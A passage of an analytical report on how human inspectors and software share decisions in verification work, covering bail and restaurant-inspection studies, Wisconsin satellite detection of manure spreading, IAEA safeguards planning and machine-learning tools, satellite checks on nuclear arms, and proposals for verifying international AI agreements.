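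Other research is similarly mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations hired worse staff. They also cite a study of a child-maltreatment hotline where call workers used their discretion well, as they were more likely to override the software when it had miscalculated the risk score.

Following the software more closely does not always help either. *Routinized Deference* (2025) reports that after US child protection agencies adopted screening algorithms, the share of investigations that confirmed abuse or neglect fell substantially, while the number of investigations did not rise. It argues that staff under time pressure came to accept the software's recommendations by default instead of analysing each case. The fall could have other causes, such as agencies investigating different kinds of cases, so this is weaker evidence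 of automation bias than an experiment would provide.

### Discretion by track record

If a few people override an algorithm well and most do not, an organisation could give more decision authority to those with a good record. The bail study supports this idea in one important respect, because about two-thirds of a judge's estimated advantage in the first half of her cases carried over to the second half, though the estimate is imprecise. Credentials were a poor substitute for a record, since years of experience, a law degree and a past as a prosecutor did not predict skill. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

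But a useful record requires many decisions. The average judge in the study had about 610 cases and, at the overall override rate of 18%, about 110 overrides. Distinguishing someone whose overrides are right 60% of the time from someone who is guessing takes about 200 overrides with known outcomes. An inspector who departs from a ranking ten times a year would need two decades to make that many.

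A manager who promoted inspectors based on only a few overrides would reward luck. If 60 inspectors each made ten overrides by guessing, about three of them would be right at least eight times.

The outcome data are also incomplete. When an inspector skips the top-ranked site for another, her office learns what was at the second site but not what she would have found at the first. Angelova and colleagues could estimate the missing outcomes because dozens of judges handled comparable defendants. An inspectorate that assigns each country to one specialist cannot make a similar comparison, because a specialist with a compliant country will find little however well she chooses.

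Recorded inspection outcomes may also depend on who did the inspecting. Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection*, cite a study in which pairs of health inspectors reported separately on the same inspections and disagreed 60% of the time. They also cite figures showing that US nuclear inspectors found violations at anywhere from under 10% to over 60% of the reactors they visited. A strict inspector could look skilled because she reports more violations, and an algorithm trained on her reports would send others back to the same places.

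An inspectorate could instead judge overrides by the reasons given for them. If inspectors wrote a short reason for every override, the office could pool all the cases that cited, for example, something seen on an earlier visit, and check whether those overrides did better than the ranking. This would produce evidence faster than separate records for each inspector. Test cases with known answers, like those proposed earlier for satellite analysts, could add more evidence, at least for decisions based on images.

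### Manure on Wisconsin's snow

Rothbacher and colleagues studied a task much closer to satellite verification. Wisconsin livestock farms with at least 1,000 "animal units", a standard measure of herd size, may not spread liquid manure on their fields in February and March, or solid manure on frozen or snow-covered ground, because it can wash into rivers and wells. The state relies mainly on the farms' own reports and on complaints. Chugg, Rothbacher and colleagues had already trained software to detect dark patches of manure on snow in near-daily satellite images (*Detecting Environmental Violations with Satellite Imagery in Near Real Time*, 2022). In one check of more than 30 apparent spreadings, they found public reports from the farm for only 13, and only four of those reports mentioned the event.

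In February and March 2023, the software searched 40,995 images of the area around known large farms. The researchers sent its detections to two organisations that worked separately. At the state's Department of Natural Resources, office staff first examined each detection, often comparing it with summer images that revealed trees, buildings and roads. They passed the likely ones to regional specialists, who contacted or visited the farms. The Environmental Law and Policy Center, an advocacy group, tried to send volunteers to every detection it received, though they could look only from public roads.

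| | State agency | Advocacy group |
|---|---|---|
| Detections received | 533 | 536 |
| Followed up in the field | 123 | 383 |
| Manure confirmed | 64 | 93 |
| Confirmed, as a share of follow-ups | 52% | 24% |

The volunteers made 90% of their visits within a day of receiving the detection and all of them within four days. Speed mattered because fresh snow or a thaw could hide the evidence. They couldn't see the field in about a quarter of their visits, so the 24% understates how often the software was right. When they could see it, they confirmed manure 33% of the time.

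Rothbacher and colleagues credit the office filter with a large improvement. Low-scoring detections were much less likely to be real than high-scoring ones before filtering, but just as likely among the detections that passed. The state's specialists therefore made far fewer wasted trips than they would have without the filter.

#### What the filter may have missed

The agency did not check the detections it set aside, and the researchers' calculations assume that none was real. A small overlap between the two trials suggests that some were, because volunteers checked 24 detections that the agency had also received but not followed up, and they found manure at eight. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 16% to 55%, and the volunteers mostly visited high-scoring detections. But if even a tenth of the agency's 410 unchecked detections were real, it missed about 41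 spreadings, compared with the 64 it confirmed.

The filter therefore reduced commission errors but probably also rejected some correct flags. An office that judged it only by the share of successful trips would see the improvement but not any wrongly rejected flags. Sending a specialist to a random sample of the rejected detections would have revealed both.

The software also missed some spreadings. Volunteers reported 34 they had found by chance, and 29 of the reports were precise enough to map. Of these, 14 were outside the area the software searched, and two had scores too low for follow-up. The other 13 were inside the area, but the software did not detect them. When the researchers checked the images themselves, they could see only one of the 13, largely because of clouds and poor or missing pictures. An independent search of the same images would therefore have helped little, and finding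 the other 12 required people on the ground.

#### Few of the confirmed cases were violations

Only 11 of the agency's 64 confirmed cases broke the rules. The agency attributed 27 to spreading before February and 23 to farms small enough to be exempt, and three were legal for technical reasons. The software could recognise manure but could not determine when it was spread or how large the herd was.

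In some cases, the agency may have accepted a false explanation. Rothbacher and colleagues compared the 27 claims of earlier spreading with older satellite images. The images supported 18 claims and left four unclear, but in five cases they showed that the manure had appeared in February. The agency's specialists were diligent in other ways, such as by phoning small farms to confirm that the manure was theirs. But the older images already existed, and checking them before accepting an explanation would have taken little effort.

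Staff told the researchers that complaints normally reveal one or two such violations a year, so 11 in two months was a large increase. The agency still doubted that the system was worth the effort unless it could separate legal from illegal spreading. The advocacy group was more enthusiastic because it also wanted to document legal spreading that might harm rivers. Detections of legal spreading were therefore false positives for the agency but useful evidence for the group, although both found manure at similar rates for detections with similar scores. This suggests that an agency may seem to underrate an algorithm because it wants the algorithm to find something else.

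### How far the results apply to treaties

Boston's simplest algorithm ranked restaurants by their average past violations, and the city had more than 30,000 inspection records from about nine years. A treaty inspectorate may have no recorded violations at almost all of its sites, so this method would rank those sites equally. Violations were also so common in Boston that a few hundred visits were enough to compare the rankings. Even the restaurants that only the inspectors had picked averaged 6.8 points. If only one visit in a thousand uncovered a violation, the same pilot would probably have found none.

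Chugg and colleagues used a method that can estimate an unknown violation rate without visiting every site. They divided the satellite results into groups by the software's confidence, including a group of images in which it had detected nothing, and examined a sample of each. For each group, they multiplied the share of the sample that showed manure by the size of the group, then added up the results:

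*estimated total = sum over groups of (real cases in the sample ÷ sample size) × size of the group*

Real cases made up 61% of the highest-confidence group and 4% of the group where the software had detected nothing. The estimated total was 951 spreadings near 330 farms in February and March 2022, with a likely range of about 700 to 1,200. This estimate includes only spreadings that people could see in the images.

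This works far less well for rare violations. In the earlier hypothetical of 10,000 sites, the software missed one violation among about 9,500 unflagged sites. A sample of 120, the number of images without detections that Chugg and colleagues examined, would have about a 1% chance of including it. Even if an inspectorate found no violations in such a sample, the software could still have missed more than 200. An inspectorate can therefore use the method to discover that its software is very bad, but not to show that it is good enough.

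#### Violators who learn the ranking

The Wisconsin farms had little reason to hide from satellites, since hardly anyone was checking. That could change if Wisconsin used the software every winter. Rothbacher and colleagues cite research in which monitored parties changed their behaviour to weaken a monitoring system or fought to prevent its use, and cases in which local governments shut down pollution monitors before expected peaks. A farm that knew the search area could truck its manure a few kilometres further, and a country could likewise build a secret plant far from all its declared sites.

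Human discretion makes a ranking harder to exploit only if that discretion is hard to predict. Boston's inspectors favoured older restaurants, a habit that the owner of a new one could have noticed. An inspector's rules of thumb may just give a violator something else to learn, a problem that random inspections avoid. Overriding the ranking is more useful when it rests on information that the inspected state does not know the inspector has.

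If a simple ranking works about as well as a complicated one, as Boston's results suggest, an inspectorate can more easily explain to governments why they were selected. But a government that understands the ranking can also work out how to score low on it, so the inspectorate has to choose between explaining the ranking and keeping it secret.

#### The cost of a visit that finds nothing

In Boston, every restaurant was due for inspection, so the algorithm affected only the order of visits, and a visit did not imply an accusation. The closest treaty equivalent is a routine inspection of declared sites. Letting software set the order of these inspections carries little political risk, and inspectors who override it for convenience do limited harm as long as they still visit every site.

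The Wisconsin follow-ups were more like special inspections, because each one began with a suspicion. Of the 123 follow-ups, 112 ended without finding a violation. The agency worried about keeping farmers' trust, even though it had legal power over them and many follow-ups needed only a phone call. A treaty inspectorate with the same success rate would have to defend about ten fruitless requests for access for every one that led to a finding of a violation. Governments might tolerate that if most requests were for an explanation or a document, and inspectors travelled only when the answer conflicted with other evidence.

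A ranking may also change the consequences of a decision for the person who makes it. In Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, some bail judges received explicit recommendations for certain cases but not for others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright finds the results consistent with recommendations changing the consequences of certain decisions for judges, and a judge might well expect less blame for a mistake if the algorithm had recommended the same decision. An inspector who skips a low-ranked site could use the ranking as an excuse if the site later proves to hold a weapons plant, but she has no such excuse if she overrides the ranking, angers a government and finds nothing. An inspectorate that wants her to use her judgment would have to protect her when a well-reasoned override turns out to be wrong.

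## The IAEA: software that sorts evidence and inspectors who judge it

The IAEA must choose which places to visit because there are far more than its staff could see. In 2025 it made nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, or about eight a day, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency also maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. At one image per satellite pass, 2,800 images would cover a single site for little more than a year. Analysts therefore exclude most of the world when they choose which images to buy, before any software examines them.

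### Who decides where inspectors go

Planning starts with declarations, in which states tell the agency how much nuclear material they hold and where. States with an Additional Protocol also describe related places, such as uranium mines. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that national intelligence services can also volunteer tips about secret sites. Safeguards once concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Baker finds no known major failure under the Additional Protocol, though an undiscovered plant would not appear in that record.

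IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how a "state evaluation group" of safeguards staff currently turns this information into a plan for each state. The group lists the paths by which the state could obtain material for a weapon, such as diverting declared fuel or building a secret enrichment plant, and estimates how long each would take. A path of two years or less is "near term", and one of five years or more is "long term". Shorter paths and those with more sensitive material get higher detection goals. The group then sets targets for detecting the steps on each path and chooses inspections and other measures to meet them.

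| Decision | Who makes it | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|
| What to declare | The state | Accounting reports and other declarations |
| Goals and measures for the state | The state evaluation group, subject to review by senior managers and a committee and approval by the head of the safeguards department | The state-level approach and a yearly plan |
| Which containers to measure | A random draw | The inspection results |
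| Whether to request access to another location | The agency | A written notice with the reasons and planned activities |
| Whether the state has broken its agreement | The Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states | The Board's decision |

Inspectors have the least discretion when they choose containers. A standard formula gives the number to measure:

*n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))*

Here *N* is the number of containers, *d* is the number a state would have to empty to get enough material for a bomb, and *β* is the acceptable chance of missing all of them. In a store of 1,000 containers where a state would have to empty 50, a 90% chance of detection requires 45 measurements. An inspector who replaced some of the 45 with containers she found suspicious would weaken that guarantee, though she could measure the suspicious ones in addition to the 45.

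The agency has more room for judgment when it requests visits to other locations, which the Additional Protocol calls complementary access. Under the protocol, the agency must not "mechanistically or systematically" seek to verify the extra information that states provide. A program that requested a visit to every site above a certain score would be hard to reconcile with that clause. If the agency has a question about a declaration, it must normally let the state answer before asking for access.

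### The dispute over the state-level concept

The agency used to plan inspections mainly by type of facility, so similar reactors got similar inspections in every country. Under the state-level concept, it plans for the state as a whole, and can inspect similar reactors differently if one country could turn its spent fuel into a weapon sooner than another.

The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) presented the Board with a state-level approach to safeguards. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2014), governments then wanted to know which states it would cover, whether the agency could vet all the data it needed, and whether the investigation of Iran was a trial run for all other states. Russia had been asking since 2012 whether information from third parties would make safeguards biased and subjective.

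In *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov* (2014), Berdennikov acknowledged the claim that the concept would save effort by focusing on points of real concern, but warned that it made safeguards prone to politicization. He wanted assurance that technical analysis, not "individual or collective biased thinking or prejudices", determined changes in how often and how intensively the agency inspected a state.

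Russia's objection also appeared in *Supplementary Document to the IAEA DG's 2013 Report on the State Level* (2014), a post on the legal blog Arms Control Law. The post argued that once a state was on the "naughty list", the agency would assume bad intent and monitor every conceivable path to a weapon, even without evidence. It added that the five recognised nuclear powers would probably never accept such treatment themselves.

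Planning inspections by facility type was not neutral either. It directed most inspections to countries with large declared nuclear industries, however open they were, and did little to find secret plants. The disagreement is over which differences between states should affect how they are inspected. Few governments would object to more inspections in a country that can enrich uranium than in one with a single research reactor. Extra inspections are harder to defend when they are based on an intelligence tip the inspected state cannot see, or on an official's impression that the state is hiding something.

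The IAEA replied in its *Supplementary Document to the Report on the Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) that the concept stayed within the existing legal framework. The document limited the "state-specific factors" to six. Two are fairly objective: the state's safeguards agreement and current conclusion, and its nuclear capabilities. The others are the competence of its nuclear authority, the agency's ability to use certain measures there, the state's cooperation, and the agency's past experience with it. Some of these still call for judgment, since one official might interpret a late reply as obstruction while another might blame a short-staffed ministry.

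The Board took note of the document, which means it received the report without endorsing it. The political dispute continued. Hibbs (2020) wrote that Washington and Moscow had been drifting apart over nuclear verification for about a decade.

#### The revised procedure

In 2019 the IAEA began to revise its method so that different evaluation groups would treat similar states alike. It reports that it completed the project in 2023 and adopted the procedure described above in 2024. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia and the United States, and from the European Commission helped define a model secret plant with standard processing times. Evaluation groups use these times to estimate how quickly a state could complete a path, and new software helps them apply the method consistently.

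Detection goals now depend on the state's technical capabilities, its agreement and the nature of the agency's safeguards conclusion about it. The agency says this lets it "differentiate between States without discrimination". Less objective factors, such as cooperation, are not among these criteria, though they could still influence which measures a group chooses.

By mid-2025 the agency had applied the procedure to 45 states, all of which had an Additional Protocol and a "broader conclusion", the agency's finding that all their nuclear material was in peaceful use. For almost all of them, the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell. These states are the easiest cases politically. The agency is still adapting the method for states without the broader conclusion, where accusations of bias are more likely.

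### Consistent plans can share the same mistake

The IAEA describes the results of the new procedure as reproducible. If two groups with the same information reach the same plan, one official's prejudice has less influence, which answers much of Berdennikov's complaint. But both groups could still choose the wrong places to inspect.

The software still depends on human judgment, because people chose the standard processing times, the two-year and five-year limits and the detection goals. Suppose the standard times imply that a state could complete a certain path in 24 months, which makes the path near term. If the experts had made one stage a month longer, the path would take 25 months and fall into the next category, which has a lower priority. The same would happen for every other state close to the limit. A mistake in the standard could therefore distort the plans for many of the 45 states,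 whereas a mistake by one evaluation group distorts the plan for only one.

One advantage of a shared standard over dozens of separate judgments is that governments can argue about it openly. The agency held informal consultations on the procedure with 25 members of the Board, and it consults each state's nuclear authority about that state's plan. Publishing every detection goal would go too far, since a violator could use the goals to find the path that inspectors watch least.

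Whether the software makes choices more consistent or only hides the judgment in its design therefore depends partly on who can examine the design. The agency could also test the procedure directly by having two groups plan independently for the same state, once with the software and once without. If the plans agreed only when both groups used the software, the agreement would come from its built-in assumptions, and outside experts should examine those. To check for prejudice, the agency could remove the country's name from the file. This would work best for states with ordinary reactors, because an expert would recognise any country with an unusual fuel cycle.

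This software standardises an estimate that people make and helps them document it. As far as the agency's account shows, none of it uses machine learning to rank states or sites. Evaluation groups still choose the measures, and their managers can send a plan back.

### Software for cameras, satellite images and open sources

Machine learning has a larger role in sorting the evidence that comes in.

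| Task | Tool | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing surveillance footage | Deep-learning analysis that selects images for inspectors | By mid-2025, authorised at seven facilities in Canada and validated for one in Japan |
| Training a detector for each camera | Next Generation Model Trainer | Euratom, the EU's nuclear inspectorate, is introducing it; the IAEA plans to integrate it |
| Searching footage by written description | Models that handle both images and text | Research |
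| Collecting open-source information | Machine learning that gathers and prioritises items | In use; an analyst validates the items |
| Obtaining satellite images | Online streaming, radar and frequent repeat images | In use |
| Administrative support | A chatbot that runs offline | In use |

It is less clear how much the agency uses software to interpret satellite images. Rafael Grossi, its director general, said in a speech reported by Nuclear Engineering International that AI already helps to analyse satellite imagery. The agency's 2025 report describes better ways to obtain images but no automatic interpretation of them. At the IAEA workshop that January, experts were still proposing internal benchmarks to measure how well models perform on such images under safeguards conditions. Grossi may have been referring to limited tools or trials.

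The agency reserves findings and conclusions for people. Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), an AI-written summary of a press conference at the United Nations, reports that Grossi denied that the agency blindly follows "some mysterious AI platform" and said that AI filters and orders information while inspectors draw the conclusions. But inspectors can draw conclusions only from what the filter lets through, so it matters how much it removes.

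#### From 700 events to 11

*How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that the model trainer can reduce the camera events an inspector has to review from 700 in six months to 11. It says the tool still spots everything that matters, but does not report a false-negative rate.

*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) explains how the trainer works. A general vision model, already trained on many other images, converts each picture into a set of features. A small classifier then decides whether those features show the activity of interest, such as the movement of a fuel container. Because facilities differ too much for one model to serve them all, inspectors label examples for each camera and area. The software selects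 the images whose labels would improve the classifier most, then extends the inspectors' labels to similar images.

This design makes it harder to prove that a model misses nothing. Even if all 11 events were real activities and the model missed none, that record would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 24%. Results from many cameras would provide more data, but each camera has its own classifier, so a good average is weak evidence about the worst one.

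A classifier trained to recognise a declared activity may also miss an unusual one, such as someone diverting material in a different container or by another route. The workshop suggested exploring models that handle both images and text as a way to detect unexpected movements. Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues are developing such a toolkit at an American national laboratory (*FatCat*, 2026).

Camera footage has a great advantage over satellite coverage because the rejected events still exist and someone can look at them. If an inspector reviewed a random 5% of the 689 rejected events, she would examine about 34 more, raising her total from 11 to 45, still 94% fewer than 700. She should not be the person who trained the model, because she might repeat the assumptions behind her own labels. However, the labelling experiment by Iuzzolino and colleagues suggests that another inspector who has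 seen only the finished selection may trust the model more than its trainer does.

### Reading the AI's answer first

Much of an evaluation group's work is reading declarations, inspection reports, trade records and news. The closest study is from a neighbouring field, nuclear safety. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) examines what could happen when regulators use AI to summarise applications, check them for gaps and suggest findings. These regulators' reviews can last months or years, so they don't have to decide within seconds whether to accept the AI's answer.

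Stein argues that this slow pace has its own dangers. A reviewer who routinely reads the AI's answer before forming her own may search less widely for other explanations. Applications are so long that she has a strong incentive to accept the software's finding that nothing is missing. After many correct outputs, she may treat the lack of a warning as evidence that there is no problem, and she may lose the skill she would need to find one. Her colleagues may each assume that someone else has checked.

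High accuracy makes this habit harder to break. Suppose a group receives 200 AI summaries a year and its members check a random fifth of them against the original documents. If 95% of the summaries are right, the members will find about two wrong ones a year. If 99% are right, the members will find about one every two and a half years, and could easily conclude that checking is a waste of time.

There is little direct evidence, as Stein acknowledges, because regulators have only begun to use such tools. Most of the figures come from medicine. In controlled studies, clinicians changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after automated advice in 6% to 11% of cases. In another experiment, an accurate AI model raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model's advice came with explanations,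 accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, which was not a significant improvement.

Stein's claim that the harm is more than three times the benefit holds only for the lower benefit figure. On these numbers, AI would still improve average accuracy if fewer than about 20% to 28% of its outputs were flawed in this way. The medical evidence is therefore no reason to keep AI out of document review. It also cannot show the effects of years of use, because the clinicians spent only a short time on each case. Stein's account of gradual dependence is plausible and fits the finding that clinicians became worse at finding tumours after three months with AI support, but nobody has yet tested it on nuclear reviewers.

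Written records offer some protection if the reviewer has worked out the reasons herself. A file that repeats the AI's reasoning only looks like a review, and the farm-programme trial suggests that its author may not notice. Stein cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors, while merely following a procedure did not give the same protection. Another signature on a state's evaluation may therefore do little unless the person signing expects to explain the evidence.

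Stein recommends independent verification, links from each output to the underlying evidence, and periodic reviews without AI. An evaluation group could do this with moderate extra work because it has several members. One member could read a sample of the original documents and record her view before opening the AI's summary. The others could start from the summary, and the group would then discuss any differences. Over time, the group would learn which kinds of evidence the software tends to leave out.

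The IAEA's chatbot provides administrative support, so these dangers are limited for now. They would grow if staff began using it to summarise evidence about states. The workshop report calls invented but plausible answers an inevitable feature of current language models. It describes a method in which the model retrieves documents and cites them in its answer. The citations make the answer easier to check, but a reader who follows every one can still miss a document the model did not retrieve.

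### What inspectors notice inside a plant

Inspectors in the field can see things that no camera or document has recorded. Governments and companies have offered them tablets, headsets and other devices for decades, but in *Brain Science and International Nuclear Safeguards*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues found little formal assessment of how new software affected the way safeguards staff think. The Sandia researchers therefore ran their own experiments before turning to the visual-search tasks with simulated AI.

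An escort usually leads inspectors through a plant, and the inspectors should notice if the route is roundabout or avoids an area they used to pass through. *Human Performance Testing for Cognitive Science-Informed Information Provision for International Nuclear Safeguards*, by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 60 Sandia employees followed a guide through a two-storey industrial building. The guide pointed out eight landmarks. Some participants had no map, some studied one beforehand, and some studied it and also carried it.

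Afterwards, participants who had carried the map were better at pointing towards the landmarks than those who had no map. Those who had only studied the map scored in between, and their advantage over the group without a map was not statistically significant. All the groups did about equally well at finding a shortcut and drawing the route.

The participants also looked at photographs and said whether they had seen the objects on the tour. Those who had carried a map took longer than the group without one to recognise objects the guide had not pointed out. They were also the least accurate on these objects, although that difference was not significant.

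Sandia National Laboratories' *How to multitask when nuclear nonproliferation is on the line* states the finding more boldly, saying that a map helps people identify landmarks but limits their awareness of everything else. The experiment's evidence for limited awareness was slower recognition, which suggests that people paid less attention but does not prove that they missed more. Even so, Sandia sensibly advises studying the map in advance and leaving it behind if noticing the surroundings matters more than learning the layout. An undeclared pipe will not be on the map, and a tablet that highlighted rooms of interest could similarly distract an inspector from it.

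Lists can also affect what people notice. In another experiment, 15 employees compared an inspector's list of items with the facility's list. They worked fastest when both lists were in roughly the same order, and colour-coding by location also saved time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats, but people missed more swapped digits when the order matched, apparently because they had come to expect the entries to agree. An operator who arranges a list to match the inspector's saves her time, but may also make a false serial number harder to spot.

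The background colour of the screen changed up to four times while the participants compared each pair of lists. They had to report the changes but noticed only 40% to 60% of them, and the format of the lists made no significant difference. About half the participants noticed most of the changes and the other half noticed few or none, so an inspection team might gain more by choosing someone observant to watch the surroundings than by redesigning the list.

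Inspectors then have to pass on what they notice to the people who plan the next visit. In *Testing Human Performance in Simulated In-Field Safeguards Information Environments*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues point out that weeks or months can pass between visits, and that one team often learns from another mostly through documents. To imitate this, the researchers gave people 12 minutes with each of four boards covered in industrial-looking parts. Some took notes by hand, some took photographs and some did both. Two days or six months later, they looked for changes on similar boards. In other tests, a new person looked for the changes using someone else's notes.

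According to Sandia National Laboratories, people with cameras detected changes more accurately, but they worked more slowly and often lost track of where on the board an object had been. They were also more confident, even when they were wrong. Among people with only pen and paper, those who both wrote and drew did better. The researchers recommend that inspectors who take photographs also write down where they stood and which way the camera faced. An evaluation group would need those details to check a confident report with many pictures.

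## Proposals to verify nuclear and AI agreements with satellites and software

Inspectors can notice things that cameras miss, but only if the host state lets them in. Russia has stopped admitting American inspectors to its nuclear bases, so some researchers have worked out how much two rival states could verify from orbit. Others have drawn up plans for agreements on AI, which would require monitoring data centres full of specialised chips. Governments have adopted none of these plans, so there are designs and supporting arguments to examine, but no error rates or records of overrides.

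### Counting nuclear weapons from orbit

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 18 inspections a year. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, this is the first time since 1972 that no treaty has capped these weapons. The two countries discussed keeping to the old limits informally, but when the treaty expired neither president had agreed to do so, and it was unclear whether an informal arrangement would include verification.

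Three months earlier, in *Inspections without Inspectors*, Morić and Korda (2025) had proposed an interim arrangement. Each side would keep to New START's limits, resume exchanging data about its forces, and show its weapons to the other's satellites. Morić and Korda call these displays "cooperative technical means". A state might open a silo door as a satellite passes overhead, or uncover the front of a missile so that the other side can count its re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere.

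| Object of the check | What software would do | What people would do |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers at an air base | Detect, classify and count them on radar images, then direct a sharper camera at them | Use a code painted on each bomber to check that it is where it should be |
| Missile silos and submarine tubes | No specific task | Choose the launcher and the time, and judge whether it holds a missile |
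| Warheads on a missile | No specific task | Choose the missile and count its re-entry vehicles |
| Warhead storage sites | Compare radar images for disturbed ground and raise an alert | Work out what the activity was |

The inspecting side would pick the launcher and announce its choice too late for the other side to rearrange its warheads. People would keep full authority over that choice, since Morić and Korda do not suggest that software should rank the launchers.

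Automation bias is a bigger risk at the air bases. Software would search the radar images first, and a sharper optical camera would take photographs when the sky cleared. If the software missed a bomber parked beside a hangar, and the camera photographed only the aircraft the software had found, the person checking the codes would find every one in order and never see the extra bomber. Photographing the whole base, and having someone count the bombers before seeing the software's total, would reduce this risk with little extra effort.

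#### Doubts that only a visit could settle

Some of the displays would be hard to interpret. Morić and Korda reproduce a commercial image of a submarine with its missile hatches open, showing five bumps that could be missiles in their canisters or protective water seals. Military satellites produce images about three times as sharp, which might show which they are, but governments rarely want to reveal what those satellites can see. An analyst could therefore be sure of a violation but unable to share the evidence.

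Decoys are a harder problem. Under New START, inspectors could use radiation detectors to check a host's claim that an object on a missile was not a warhead, but satellites cannot do this. Morić and Korda would either treat the number of visible re-entry vehicles as an upper limit on the number of warheads or assign a fixed number of warheads to every missile of a given type. New START similarly counted each bomber as one warhead, whatever it carried. These rules make the total less accurate, but analysts no longer have to make a judgment they have no means of making.

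They don't help with suspicious activity, however. Loading a large Russian missile into its silo takes about 12 hours, so satellites that pass more often than that should catch the cranes and trucks. But a state could load extra missiles and call the work maintenance. Inspectors at the silo might resolve the question in a day. Satellite analysts would have to wait until such "maintenance" became suspiciously frequent, or raise it in a joint commission like New START's. Patton and Podvig, in *Verification Without a Treaty*, warn that the same facts can lead to an accusation or to a quiet consultation, depending on the politics of the moment. Without visits, the outcome of more cases would probably depend on politics.

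Inspections also had weaknesses. Russia had an hour to lock down a base after the Americans announced an inspection, and inspectors saw it use that hour to move mobile launchers out. Morić and Korda add that inspections rarely uncovered direct violations, and that a refusal to cooperate was a better warning sign. In January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended its participation, the US State Department still had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits. That supports relying on satellites to detect a large build-up, but it is little evidence that they would detect small violations.

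Satellites could also make many more checks. New START allowed up to ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons, and inspectors could count the warheads on only one missile each time. If a state with 400 missiles had secretly put extra warheads on 20 of them, ten random checks would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of the 20, and 50 checks would have about a 94% chance. Even if analysts recognised an overloaded missile only half the time, 50 satellite checks would have about a 73% chance of catching the state. Repeating a weak check can make up for occasional mistakes, but it doesn't help if the state has found a way to make ten warheads look like eight in every image.

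Morić and Korda write in one place that their system could provide as much transparency as New START did, and in another that it would at first be less likely to detect cheating. The second, more modest claim is easier to defend. The system also depends on each country not interfering with the other's monitoring satellites. CSIS's *A New Era* points out that New START's ban on such interference expired with the treaty, so the two countries would have to agree to a new ban before any display could begin.

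### Human roles in proposals for AI agreements

Most proposals for AI agreements would limit or monitor the training of very large models, which takes thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors would have to check the data centres that states declare and find any they hide. The proposals differ in how much they rely on satellites, and most give little detail about who would decide where to send inspectors.

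Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, are among the more optimistic about satellites. They suggest that machine learning could search visible and infrared images for undeclared data centres, since computing equipment gives off a lot of heat. They acknowledge that a violator could build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water. Inspectors could visit declared sites periodically, stay there permanently, or arrive at short notice if a violation is suspected. Wasil and colleagues leave to future research what powers the inspecting body would have and how it would make its main decisions.

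Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that anyone could rely on spotting secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few hold AI chips, and it is hard to tell from a distance which do. Developers may also be able to spread a training run over several smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart would instead track chips from the factories that make them, since fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced types. States would declare where their chips were, and inspectors would check the locations of a random sample.

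This task would suit people better, because an inspector who compares a chip's serial number with a register can tell whether the two match, a certainty that satellite analysts seldom have. Software could still send her to the wrong rack, but she could reliably discover the error by checking the serial number. Inspectors would still have to look for chips smuggled out of the system, and the plan for locating chips sets no rule for deciding which suspected sites to visit.

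Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in a later proposal titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a ban on training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a scale that several existing models already exceed. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in declared, monitored facilities, so there would be little need to rank those facilities for visits. Outside these facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, in one place. A slightly larger collection would fit in a small room, where satellites could not detect it. To find hidden chips, they would combine intelligence work, whistleblowers, data on power use and challenge inspections, among other methods.

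#### What a human auditor would see

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says the most about human analysts. Its main methods are security features inside chips, devices attached to chips, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence. It treats satellite images and visits to suspected sites only as supplements, because a determined state could evade them.

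Chips and attached devices would produce records of what a data centre had computed, and someone or something would have to test whether the records matched the state's declarations. Baker and colleagues describe three options:

- Fixed tests, which programmers write in advance and which cannot follow up a surprising result.
- Human auditors, who can design a new test after seeing an odd result but may learn commercial or military secrets in the process.
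- AI auditors, which could also follow up odd results, and whose memory the parties could wipe afterwards. In 2025, Baker and colleagues thought it unclear when such systems would be capable and reliable enough.

To protect secrets, the parties could limit what human auditors see, at the extreme to a single "yes" or "no" on compliance. But an auditor who sees only a "yes" has no evidence for overriding it, so her approval would add nothing to the software's result. If human auditors are to catch the software's mistakes, the inspected state has to let them see some of the intermediate results, and the agreement would need to specify how much they can see.

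Baker and colleagues also suggest how to respond to an ambiguous finding. The verifying side could first ask for clarification, then sample more of the suspected state's chips and assign more analysts to the case. If doubts remained, it could use more intrusive methods, or in an emergency demand that the state switch off some of its computing clusters. These steps leave a lot of room for judgment, and Baker and colleagues do not say who would decide to move from one to the next, because their work does not focus on designing institutions.

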